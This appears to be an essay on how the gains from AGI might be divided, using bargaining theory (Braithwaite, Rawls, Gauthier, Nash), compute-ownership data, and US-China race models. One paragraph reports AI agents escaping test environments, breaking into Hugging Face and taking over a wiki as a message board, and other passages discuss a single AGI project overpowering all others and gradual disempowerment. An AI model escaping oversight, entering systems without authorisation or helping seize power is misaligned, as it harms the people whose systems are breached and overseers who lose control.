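The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite called a division of this kind fair. In a lecture, Braithwaite (1955) imagined two neighbours named Luke, who plays classical piano, and Matthew, who plays jazz trumpet. Each can hear the other through the wall, and they have to decide who plays on which evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their utilities on scales from 0 to 1.

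| What happens in the evening | Luke | Matthew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

If they can't agree, both play. That is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, who hates silence even more than noise. Because a failure to agree would hurt Matthew less, he has a threat advantage and can press for better terms. Braithwaite used his own method for putting the two men's gains on a common scale and concluded that Matthew should play on 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

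Other rules also favour Matthew. If the fallback is both men playing at once, the Nash solution gives him 13 evenings out of every 14, or about 40 out of 43. If the fallback is silence, it gives him about 30, which is still more than half because Luke rather enjoys listening to the trumpet and Matthew gets little from the piano. So about ten of his 40 evenings come from using noise rather than silence as the fallback.

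In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) objected that Braithwaite had left out morality. He changed the example to have Matthew play jazz drums and Luke play violin sonatas. If Matthew doesn't care whether Luke is playing, he already has everything he wants without an agreement, and Braithwaite's analysis would make it fair for him to drum as often as he likes. Rawls concluded, "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness." He accepted that game theory might describe how rational egoists behave, but denied that it could show what they owe each other.

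Rawls wanted people to agree on principles for judging complaints before they knew which complaints they would have. Each person would then propose rules as if an enemy were going to assign him his place in society. Matthew would be unlikely to propose that the neighbour who minds noise less should get more evenings, because he might later live next to a drummer who minds it even less than he does.

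### Starting from actual power

The economist James Buchanan thought agreements had to begin from the power people actually have. According to Econlib, an economics website, he started from anarchy, where people settle into a "natural distribution" of goods, each holding what they can take and defend. Everyone then gains by agreeing to stop fighting. In the example, the natural distribution is 40 units for the owner and 5 for the others, and disarmament frees the remaining 75. The parties then define rights, set up a state to protect them, and choose rules for collective decisions.

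In Buchanan's *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the agreement needs no moral authority beyond everyone's consent. According to Liberty Fund, the book's publisher, he wrote in the preface that precepts for living together would not be "handed down from on high". His approach has a practical advantage, because a deal that gives every party more than it could get by fighting gives every party a reason to keep it. If an outsider assigns rights without regard to power, the strong have a reason to contest them.

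But almost any agreement can pass Buchanan's test if the alternative is bad enough. He accepted that if some people were much stronger than others, the contract might amount to slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for a little more than they would otherwise have. In the example, a deal that gives the 99 people 6 units between them and the owner 114 leaves everyone better off than war would. It is hard to see why the 99 should treat their consent as a reason to think the deal fair.

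### Gauthier's middle course

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier accepted that morality is a bargain among self-interested people but rejected Buchanan's starting point. Gauthier wrote that if you seize what I have made and then offer me a deal, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply" (quoted in *24. Morals by Agreement*, 2009). In his story, masters free their slaves in return for continued service, which spares everyone the burden of coercion. Once the masters have given up their whips, the former slaves see no reason to keep serving.

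Gauthier therefore removed from the starting point anything that people had gained by making others worse off. As Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?*, this rule, which Gauthier called the Lockean proviso, forbids you to worsen someone's situation unless you have to do so to avoid worsening your own. You worsen someone's situation if you leave them worse off than they could have expected to be in your absence. Beating someone does this, but refusing to sell them bread doesn't, since they wouldn't have had your bread if you had been absent.

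Gauthier's proviso can leave the weak worse off than bargaining under the threat of war. Suppose that if the parties left each other alone, the owner would have 80 units from running her AI and the other 99 would have 20. Starting from there, equal weights give her 90 units and them 30, whereas they would get 42.5 under the threat of war. War would leave her 40 units worse off than being left alone and them only 15 worse off, which gives them a threat advantage that the proviso removes.

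If AGI let its owner fight a war and lose little, the rule would favour the 99. If she could fight and keep 115 units, bargaining from the conflict outcome would leave the 99 with 2.5 units, while Gauthier's starting point would still give them 30. A ban on threats therefore mostly protects the rich while ordinary people can still revolt, and it matters most to ordinary people after they have lost that ability.

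The figure of 80 also assumes that she acquired her holdings without making anyone worse off. If she bought the only power stations and shut off everyone else's supply, the others are worse off than if she had never existed, and her starting point should be lower. *Liberties, Not Rights*, a critique of Gauthier and Robert Nozick, argues that the proviso supports much weaker property rights than Gauthier thought, giving people wide freedom to use physical materials but few rights to stop others from interfering. The proviso is even harder to apply to unclaimed resources. If you had never existed, the rest of humanity would have your galaxies as well as their own, so on a literal reading any claim to a galaxy makes others slightly worse off.

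### Four baselines for AGI

A drafter who rejects the conflict outcome has to choose another baseline. The main candidates are what people held before AGI, what they would have had without AGI, a guaranteed floor, and equal shares.

The table applies each baseline to three people in the rich world imagined earlier, where output is $6.56 quadrillion a year, or $800,000 per person. An investor has $10 million earning 5 percent. A nurse earns $70,000 and has no savings. A farm labourer earns $2,000 and owns nothing. The equal-share row divides five-sixths of output equally and leaves the rest to bargaining. The last column gives the share of world output needed to honour the baseline for everyone. The figure for holdings is based on a 5 percent return on McKinsey's $620 trillion of real assets, and the figure for the world without AGI is based on the 2017 output of $81 trillion.

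| Baseline | Investor | Nurse | Labourer | Share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holdings before AGI | $500,000 | $0 | $0 | 0.5% |
| World without AGI | $500,000 | $70,000 | $2,000 | 1.2% |
| Floor of $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | 5% |
| Equal shares | $667,000 | $667,000 | $667,000 | 83% |

Protecting earlier holdings favours people with property. The nurse's most valuable asset is her ability to work, which no property register lists. This baseline also needs a date, and a date in the past is safer. If a government announced that holdings on the eve of AGI would count, people would rush to acquire property before then.

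A world without AGI is a better baseline for the nurse because it includes wages. It also reflects the complaint many people would make that nobody asked them before building the AGI that took their job. It does much less for the labourer, who would have been poor anyway. It also gets harder to apply with time, since nobody can work out what a person born in 2060 would have earned in 2090 if AGI had never existed. It therefore makes most sense as a guarantee for people already alive.

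Setting a floor doesn't require guessing what people would have had without AGI, and it raises the labourer's income twentyfold. But the nurse could lose $30,000 a year under a deal that meets the floor. A drafter could fix this by promising each person the floor or what they would have had without AGI, whichever is higher.

Equal shares would give all three people, including the investor, more than they have now. At a 5 percent return, only people with more than about $13 million would receive less from an equal share than their wealth earns today. An investor with a large stake in AI might still object, because she would compare her equal share with what her stake could earn after AGI if she didn't have to divide the earnings.

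The costs in the last column should make people suspicious of a promise that AGI will leave nobody worse off. The owners of AI could meet the first three baselines together for less than 7 percent of output and keep the rest. This would be a Pareto improvement over the present, but a handful of people could still end up with more than nine-tenths of the world's income.

### The 120 units from an equal baseline

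Now suppose the 100 people start with equal claims to 100 of the 120 units, and agreement adds the other 20. The owner's baseline is 1 unit, and the other 99 people's combined baseline is 99. As before, each side gets its baseline plus its weight times the surplus. If the two sides have equal weights, the owner gets 1 + 10 = 11 units and the others get 99 + 10 = 109. If her weight is 0.8, she gets 1 + 16 = 17 and they get 99 + 4 = 103.

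| Starting point | Owner's weight | Owner | Other 99 | Owner's share as a multiple of each other person's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict, 40 and 5 | 0.5 | 77.5 | 42.5 | 180 |
| Conflict, 40 and 5 | 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 495 |
| Equal shares, 1 and 99 | 0.5 | 11 | 109 | 10 |
| Equal shares, 1 and 99 | 0.8 | 17 | 103 | 16 |

The baseline matters much more than the weights here. Replacing the conflict outcome with equal shares leaves the owner with 66.5 fewer units when the weights are equal and 83 fewer when her weight is 0.8. Raising her weight from 0.5 to 0.8 gives her 22.5 more units if the parties start from the conflict outcome but only 6 more if they start from equal shares, because an equal baseline leaves little to bargain over.

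This would change if the economy grew and the baseline didn't. With 1,200 units to share and the baseline still at 1 and 99, equal weights would give the owner 551 units and a weight of 0.8 would give her 881. The equal baseline would then protect the others only slightly better than the conflict outcome, which would give her 617.5 with equal weights. A drafter should therefore write the baseline as a fraction of the total. If it stayed at five-sixths, the owner would get 110 of the 1,200 units with equal weights, the same proportion as before.

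Even with an equal baseline, the owner ends up with at least ten times as much as anyone else when the 99 bargain as one bloc. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) makes a similar point about Rawls, who later used equal division as the benchmark for judging whether cooperation benefits everyone. Many unequal divisions improve on that benchmark for everyone, so an equal baseline rules out the worst deals without choosing among the others. Those others include the division Rawls favoured, which is best for the worst-off group, but also one that is best for the richer group and leaves the poorer group only a little above equality.

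Rawls assumed that an equal division would produce a smaller total because people would have little reason to train or work hard. If machines do the work, that argument for inequality gets weaker. The machines' owner might still have to be paid to cooperate, but a drafter should ask what she adds beyond what the machines would produce under another owner.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The parties may never agree on a fair baseline, and their talks may then end in a fight that both sides regret. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to reduce the damage, which they call a safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines it as a change to the parties' strategies that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. In symbols, if p is the set of strategies they would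 have used and f(p) is the changed set, then

u_i(f(p)) ≥ u_i(p) for every party i and every p

A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require the parties to agree on how likely either side was to back down. An ordinary deal to avoid war does, because it might leave someone worse off than if the other side had backed down.

Suppose the owner and the 99 each appoint an AI to negotiate. If the owner's AI gives way, she gets 60 units and they get 60. If the other AI gives way, she gets 95 and they get 25. If neither does, they fight, and she ends up with 40 and they with 5. The two sides can tell their AIs to negotiate as they otherwise would, but to replace any fight with a split of 77.5 for her and 42.5 for them. Nothing changes if either AI gives way, and both sides gain if neither does. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* calls this kind of arrangement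 "renegotiation". It takes effect only if both sides use it.

Keeping the negotiation unchanged is difficult. The 99 would now rather have a deadlock, which gives them 42.5 units, than give way and get 25. If their AI acted on that preference, it would hold out more often, and the owner could end up worse off for having agreed to the arrangement. Each AI therefore has to bargain as though a deadlock still meant war, and the other side has to be able to check that it does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have studied commitments that others can verify only after the event.

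*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) cites a related idea that deals with threats directly, Tobias Baumann's 2017 proposal for surrogate goals. The 99 could make their AI care as much about a worthless statue as about their farms. An extortionist could then threaten the statue just as effectively, and if he carried out the threat, the 99 would lose a statue instead of their food supply. For this to work, the extortionist must find the statue at least as good a target as the farms, and the AI must give in exactly as often as before.

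These methods can prevent a lot of destruction, but they don't make the division fair. The owner still gets 95 units whenever the other AI gives way, and an extortionist still gains whenever a threat works. Safe Pareto improvements start from what the parties would otherwise have done, so they preserve threat advantage and remove only some of the waste. A drafter should use them alongside a fair baseline if one is available, and on their own otherwise.

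### When the strong can refuse

The main objection to any moral baseline is that it can't bind someone able to ignore it. In the example, an equal-share baseline gives the owner 11 or 17 units, but she could get 40 by fighting, so she will refuse unless something else stops her. Rawls assumed that the parties were equal enough in power that "none is able to dominate the others". That would no longer be true if AGI gave one actor a decisive strategic advantage.

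Philosophers have long tried to show that even a selfish person has reason to act justly. Thomas Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who breaks his promise once the other party has kept theirs. One reply is that others will punish him or refuse to deal with him again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply works only if others are willing and able to do so, and can tell the guilty from the innocent. People who depend on the owner's machines for food may be willing to punish her but have no way to do it.

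Gauthier replied that people who keep fair bargains with others who do the same get more chances to cooperate. Critics doubt that such people can recognize each other, as this requires, although AI agents whose instructions others could inspect might make that easier. The more serious problem is that an owner who needs nobody loses nothing by missing those chances. Gauthier's story about the former slaves has the same limit, because their refusal to serve matters only to masters who need servants and have given up using force.

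So the objection succeeds against the claim that a fair baseline enforces itself. It doesn't show that actual power is the right standard. If Matthew can drum all night and nobody can stop him, Luke may have to put up with it, but he has no reason to call the arrangement fair. Rawls thought that people can tell when one of them is forced to accept terms that the other would admit are unjust. Judges, voters, soldiers and engineers can also tell, and until machines replace them, an owner needs some of them on her side. A shared standard makes it easier for them to recognize which orders they should refuse. (Owners might also accept a fair baseline for reasons of their own, especially before they know who will be strongest.)

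The example also shows how much enforcement a fair baseline would need. If the owner can still get 40 units by fighting, the 99 can get at most 80 by agreement, which leaves her with about fifty times as much as each of them. She would accept 11 units only if someone reduced her payoff from fighting by at least 29.

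## Estimating who will hold leverage

In the society of 100 people, the owner's fallback of 40 units and the others' fallback of 5 were assumptions. An adviser to a real negotiation would have to estimate both by working out what each party could withhold from the others and what it could take by force. Compute is the easiest kind of leverage to measure because a handful of companies sell nearly all AI chips and most of them publish their revenue.

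### Who owns the compute

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents it from cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half.

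Capital is concentrated in many of the same companies. *Market Actors*, an undated overview of competition in AI, values seven American technology companies at $22 trillion, or 19 percent of the $115 trillion value of all listed companies worldwide. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in a single year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years. On average, each of the four American companies plans to spend roughly nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

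Estimates of China's compute differ mostly because they count different things. The table draws on ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* and *Geopolitics of AI*.

| What the estimate counts | China's share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
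| Chips that ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Everything Chinese companies can use, including rented and smuggled chips | About 12.5% | ChinaTalk |

The ownership figures are close to measurements. Epoch AI starts from the revenue that chip sellers report and divides the chips among buyers using analysts' estimates and news reports. Smuggling is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a range equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips smuggled through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

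These shares could also change quickly. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chips sold in the past twelve months make up 60 percent of all the compute ever sold, so a drafter shouldn't base a permanent division on who owned what in 2025.

### What each party could withhold or seize

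An AI company could refuse to sell access to its best model, and a cloud company could cut off an AI company that rents from it, but neither could defend a data centre against an army. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, argues that a private company is therefore less likely than a government to end up ruling the world. The company's own government starts with far more force, can watch what the company does, and can take it over.

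Shareholders have less leverage than their wealth suggests. They can replace a board or sue it, but both work only if people obey the result. Forethought thinks that if a company's AGI obeyed only the chief executive, he would probably become an autocrat. Even if the AGI obeyed the company's normal governance, he might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or start ignoring them. If no court could stop him, shareholders would have much the same fallback as anybody else.

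Chip makers have leverage because they can withhold chips, though they have almost no power to seize resources. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all cutting-edge AI chips (Taipei Times, 2026), and Nvidia designed the chips that provide about 60 percent of AI computing power. If TSMC stopped supplying a customer, the customer's old chips would keep working, but it would fall behind rivals that were still adding chips. For example, if two rivals started with equal compute and one grew 2.5-fold in a year while the other got no new chips, the second would end the year with 40 percent as much compute as the first.

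The US government owns little AI compute, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the share held by governments and universities had shrunk. The US government's leverage comes from its power over the companies. In November 2026 it began to require licences for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The same rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia. The paper also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached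 China anyway, so the government can slow a rival down but can't cut it off completely.

China's government can withhold materials that chipmakers need. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials. China also produces more energy than the United States, which could prove critical, according to TIME, if China gets enough chips to use that energy. But a trade war would probably hurt China more than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply, and that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

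A few other states have something to bargain with. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and several countries have nuclear weapons. Most countries have neither, so if a negotiation based on leverage fails, they keep only what the powerful let them keep.

Ordinary people can strike, vote or revolt. Strikes will matter less if Restrepo is right about AGI, and votes would protect only some people. About one person in eight lives in a liberal democracy, and only about 4 percent of humanity lives in the United States, where most AI compute is. A Kenyan or a Dane can vote for a government that taxes local companies, but not for one that taxes Microsoft's data centres in Virginia.

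AI systems could themselves become a party to the bargaining if they took resources without permission. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments during the summer of 2026, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents. These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can get into computers they aren't authorized to use, but much weaker evidence that an AI could hold enough compute for long enough to bargain with it, which none has done yet.

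### Whether today's wealth decides later positions

According to one argument, people who are rich when AGI arrives will stay ahead permanently. Today it is surprisingly hard to turn money into results, because talented people are rare, hard to recognize and often more interested in a mission than in pay. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead. Once AI can do the work, anyone with enough money can run a thousand copies of the best engineer. People without capital, meanwhile, lose the usual way of getting it, which is being good at a job. Governments might tax fortunes away, but the biggest past reductions in inequality followed wars, revolutions, state collapses and plagues.

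This argument is about relative positions, and most people could still be very comfortable. If the $16 trillion that billionaires own doubled fifteen times, 1 percent of it would give everyone alive about $640,000. The billionaires would still own the other 99 percent and would make most of the decisions about what gets built.

Wealth can have this effect only if courts keep upholding property titles and existing fortunes grow about as fast as new ones. The second condition is hard to meet. If the old rich start with half of all capital and earn 19 percent a year on it, while everyone else's capital earns 20 percent, the old rich will own 30 percent after a century.

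Since 2025 researchers have debated a more general version of this worry, called gradual disempowerment, in which people gradually lose control of the economy and the state without any AI seizing power. A factory owner might let an AI run her company because her competitors have done so. If she insisted on approving each decision, the company would react more slowly and lose customers. If she let the AI decide, she would still own her shares but would no longer understand the business well enough to change what it does. Investors might also move their money to companies with less human involvement, and governments might come to depend on those companies for taxes and write rules to suit them.

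The main reply is that she could have an AI of her own. If it is loyal and as capable as anyone else's, it can copy the fastest-growing investors, and she keeps roughly her original share. Cheap AI would make this possible for small savers too. States might gain power at the expense of private owners, but people would still control the states.

The reply works only for people who can afford to save. Suppose everyone's capital earns 30 percent a year and everyone spends $20,000 a year on living expenses. After ten years, a person who starts with $10 million has about $137 million and a person who starts with $100,000 has about $526,000, so the ratio between them rises from 100 to 260. Anyone who starts with less than about $67,000 eventually runs out of money. An equal split of today's real assets would give each person $76,000, only just above that threshold.

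Both sides also assume things that nobody can measure yet. The reply depends on AI staying loyal to its owner through enormous changes, while the gradual disempowerment story depends on competition so fierce that owners and voters can't agree to slow it down. Present holdings are a reasonable first estimate of leverage in the years just after AGI, but using them to predict leverage in later decades is close to guessing.

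### When one project could dictate terms

The estimates so far assume that several parties still matter after AGI. Forethought considers how a single project might overpower all others. Whoever builds AGI first has to decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI then quickly improves itself into superintelligence, the board could automate the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it.

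Forethought thinks the outcome depends on the speed, scale and concentration of progress. Speed matters because a lead of a few months is a bigger advantage when progress is faster. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to TIME, while Dan Wang puts the gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Suppose each project's AI workforce starts to double at a steady rate once it has AGI, and the second project gets there seven months after the first. By then, the first project's workforce will have grown to 1.5 times its starting size if it doubles every year, or 128 times if it doubles every month.

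Scale is how far progress goes before it hits a limit. If growth stopped after four doublings, the leader could never be more than 16 times as strong as the follower. If those doublings were monthly, the follower would catch up after eleven months, leaving the leader only a short time to use its advantage.

Concentration is how much of this a project can do without outsiders. A project that needs new chips from Taiwan depends on TSMC and its suppliers cooperating, and other states could threaten to withhold parts or go to war unless they get a copy of the AI. An international project that included the whole supply chain would take this leverage away from everyone left outside.

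National compute totals can be misleading here, because the leader will be a single project rather than a country. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that both countries' chips are spread over many companies. Parrack puts America's advantage over China in compute at about nine to one, but if China pooled all its compute, it would have about as much as OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. Pooling it would be difficult, since chips in different cities and on different cloud contracts don't easily work as one machine. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of the biggest American one.

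A lead in compute gives a smaller lead in research speed. Parrack guesses that a US company with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of its compute advantage. He also warns that China could erase most of a US lead overnight by stealing a model, and that American companies are not on course to protect themselves from state spies.

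So the present gaps in compute and model quality are known fairly well, but the speed and scale of progress after AGI are conjecture. They also determine which fallbacks are realistic. If progress is slow, a fight might leave the owner in the example with 40 of the 120 units, but if it is fast she might keep 115, so a drafter should test any proposal against both figures. (The same uncertainty gives the parties a reason to make agreements before a leader emerges.)

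### The race for the solar system

Rivals can erode a lead on Earth by copying the leader's methods. Copying might not be enough in space, because a rival who learns how to collect sunlight still needs sunlight that nobody else has taken. The Sun gives off about 18 trillion times the energy humanity uses now, so whoever collected most of it would have a far larger economy than any on Earth.

The usual proposal is to send machines into space to mine asteroids or Mercury and build solar collectors and more machines like themselves. If a million tonnes of such machinery doubled every month, it would grow to 10^23 kilograms, about a third of Mercury's mass, in just under four years. With yearly doubling, it would take about 46 years.

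If two parties start at the same size and grow at the same rate until nothing is left to claim, their final shares depend on how many times the first party doubled before the second started. A head start of seven months gives the first party more than 99 percent of the total if holdings double monthly, but only 60 percent if they double yearly, which the other party could accept. A latecomer could compensate by starting bigger, but the cost rises quickly with the delay. If a fleet of collectors triples every year, a rival who starts four years late has to launch 81 times as many to catch up. Matching an initial investment of $500 million would then cost about $40 billion.

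All of this is conjecture. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself on Earth, let alone one that can refine ore and make computer chips in space while radiation damages it. A shortage of one material could slow everything else. Sending the energy back to Earth would be hard, so a fleet near the Sun might not help its owner much in a dispute over Taiwan. A rival might also weaken the leader's hold by putting collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade the leader's. And if progress on Earth is fast enough to make such a fleet possible, one project may have overpowered the others before the fleet launches.

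There is still a good case for settling the rules early. The Outer Space Treaty sets no limit on how much sunlight a company may collect, and a serious attempt to collect a large share of it would look much like ordinary asteroid mining in its first years. A cap on each party's share of industrial capacity in space would be easiest to agree on while everyone's share is close to zero, although somebody would have to enforce it. Waiting until the danger was obvious would leave little time, because a party that collected a thousandth of the Sun's output would need only ten more doublings to collect all of it.

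## Getting the powerful to agree

In the society of 100 people, the owner of the AI would reject an equal share because she could get far more by fighting. She might have gladly accepted one before anyone knew who the owner would be. Suppose each person has the same chance of becoming the owner, who will get 77.5 of the 120 units and leave about 0.43 for each of the others. With logarithmic utility, this lottery is worth the same to each person as a guaranteed 0.45 units, so they would all much rather agree in advance to take 1.2 units each. But a person whose chance of becoming the owner is above about 20 percent does better by refusing.

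This kind of uncertainty might lead strong parties to accept shares that are more equal than what their leverage would eventually win. They might also accept them because rivals who want to avoid a race need a division they can all agree on, and equal shares are an obvious candidate.

### A gamble between two powers

The same reasoning applies to Forethought's example of the United States and China. If they race for a decisive strategic advantage, the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Alternatively, they could promise that each will get 5,000. The model assumes that both countries agree on the odds of winning the race.

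Both countries value resources by the base-10 logarithm, so 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0. If p is the American chance of winning, the expected utility of racing for the United States is

p × 4 + (1 − p) × 0 = 4p

A guaranteed amount r is as good as the race when log₁₀ r = 4p, or r = 10^(4p). At even odds (p = 0.5), that is 10², or 100 units. Each country should therefore accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units, even though the race would give it about 5,000 on average.

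The logarithm of 5,000 is about 3.7, so the United States accepts an even split if 4p is at most 3.7, which means p is at most 0.925. China's chance of winning is 1 − p, so by the same reasoning it accepts if p is at least 0.075. Both accept if the American chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent.

A country that would accept 5,000 units may still be able to get more. At even odds, any split that gives each side from 1 to 99 percent is better for both than racing. The table gives the least that each side would accept as the odds change. It also gives the amount the favourite would get under the Nash solution with equal weights if the alternative to a deal is the race.

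| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts | Least the other side accepts | Favourite's amount under the Nash solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 60% | 251 | 40 | About 5,950 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | About 7,850 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | About 8,850 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | About 9,400 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | About 9,850 |

A favourite with an 80 percent chance of winning the race would prefer an even split to racing, but ordinary bargaining would give it more than three-quarters of the total. Uncertainty makes equal shares possible over a wide range of odds, but likely only when the odds are nearly even, unless something else leads the parties toward equality.

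The assumption that both sides agree on the odds also matters a lot. If each country put its own chance at 95 percent, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and no division of 10,000 would satisfy both. Mistakes like that are easy to make when each government knows much more about its own unreleased AI models than about its rival's.

### How afraid of losing a state has to be

If each country values every unit equally, the gain from a deal disappears. Whatever the odds, the least the two countries would accept adds up to 10,001 units, and the deal has only 10,000 to divide. At even odds, for example, the race is worth 5,000.5 units to each side, while an even split gives each 5,000. Such countries would need a different reason to share, such as the race destroying part of the prize. If a fifth of it were lost, so that the winner got 8,000 units, both would accept an even split when the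 American chance of winning was between 37.5 and 62.5 percent.

Most of the gain in the model therefore comes from an assumption about how much states dread ending up with almost nothing. This is easier to see with a more demanding deal, in which the two countries agree to divide the 10,000 units equally among everyone alive. The United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's people and would get 420 units, while China would get about 1,720.

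| How each country values resources | What the race is worth at even odds | American odds at which both accept 5,000 each | American odds at which both accept equal shares for everyone alive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithm | 100 | 8% to 92% | 19% to 66% |
| Square root | 2,550 | 30% to 70% | None |
| Every unit equally | 5,000.5 | None | None |

According to the first row, the United States should trade a 50 percent chance of controlling nearly everything for about 4 percent of it. An American president seems unlikely to sign that treaty, which is a reason to doubt that governments are as cautious as logarithmic utility implies.

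Logarithmic utility describes a family that wants food, a house and good medicine reasonably well. It fits badly for a leader who wants every galaxy to follow one ideology, because that leader values the last galaxy about as much as the first. In its work on goods that everybody values, Forethought says it is "massively uncertain" about people's long-run preferences. Some of today's behaviour is consistent with people spending a fixed fraction of their resources on each kind of good, but nobody has observed anyone choose between one galaxy and a thousand.

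The case for an agreement also depends on how much the loser would keep. If a defeated country could count on keeping 100 units instead of 1, the race would be worth 1,000 units at even odds, and the range of winning chances in which both countries accept an even split would shrink to between 15 and 85 percent. Two governments that expected the winner to treat the loser decently would therefore have less reason to sign an agreement.

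### People outside the two countries

A treaty that promises the United States and China 5,000 units each treats the two states equally, but not people. If both governments shared their units evenly among their citizens, an American would get about four times as much as a Chinese citizen, and a Kenyan would get nothing. The treaty also wouldn't require either government to share, so a ruling party could keep all 5,000 of its country's units.

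Forethought compares early deals to the thought experiments of Harsanyi and Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society before they know their own place in it. Harsanyi argued that they would choose whatever gave the highest average well-being. Once the parties learn who is stronger, the terms reflect threats and outside options instead. Forethought accepts that the comparison is imperfect because real parties know something about their positions. That knowledge hurts everyone except the two powers. For example, Kenyans can be almost certain that Kenya won't win the race, so the race is worth about 1 unit to Kenya, and neither power needs to offer it more than that.

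If the logarithmic model is right, the two powers would nevertheless lose little utility by including the rest of the world. If they set aside a fifth of everything for people in other countries, each would get 4,000 units and would prefer that to racing unless its chance of winning was above 90 percent. If they set aside half, that threshold would drop only to 85 percent. Other countries should ask for such a fraction while the odds are close to even, because when one power has a 99 percent chance of winning, the two powers' minimums leave only 879 units for everything else.

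Outsiders also have reasons to welcome a deal that gives them nothing directly. A single ruler could impose one set of values everywhere and leave people nowhere else to go. With two independent powers, people could compare two systems, possibly move between them, and trade with both. This gives Kenya some reason to prefer two powers to one, though it would still be subject to their rule.

### Why the favourite might wait

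Delay shrinks, on average, the surplus from a deal, meaning what is left after each side gets the least it would accept. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, and next year a test of some new system will move that chance to 95 or 65 percent, with equal probability. The average is still 80, as it has to be if both governments are already using what they know. The surplus is 8,409 units now. After the test it will be 3,688 if the chance rises to 95 percent and 9,577 if it falls to 65, which averages 6,632. News that could go either way lowers the expected surplus because a move toward certainty reduces the surplus by more than an equal move toward even odds raises it.

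The favourite can still gain by waiting. Under a rule that gives each side its minimum plus half the surplus, the United States would get 5,789 units today. After the test it would get either 8,154 or 5,187. With logarithmic utility, that prospect is worth about as much to it as a guaranteed 6,500, so it would rather wait. China would get 4,211 units today, while bargaining next year is worth only about 2,980 to it. China can avoid the delay by offering the United States 6,700 units immediately and keeping 3,300, which both sides prefer to waiting.

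Forethought concludes that both powers should want the earliest possible deal, whatever the odds. In this example, both can gain from an early deal, but the weaker side gives up 900 units to get one. Anyone who wants equal shares as well as an early agreement has to act before a clear favourite emerges.

### Equal weight as a focal point

The economist Thomas Schelling described another way for parties to agree. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, usually at noon. The station's only special merit as a meeting place was that each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such an option a focal point, and he argued that focal points also settle bargains in which many divisions would be better for everyone than no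 deal.

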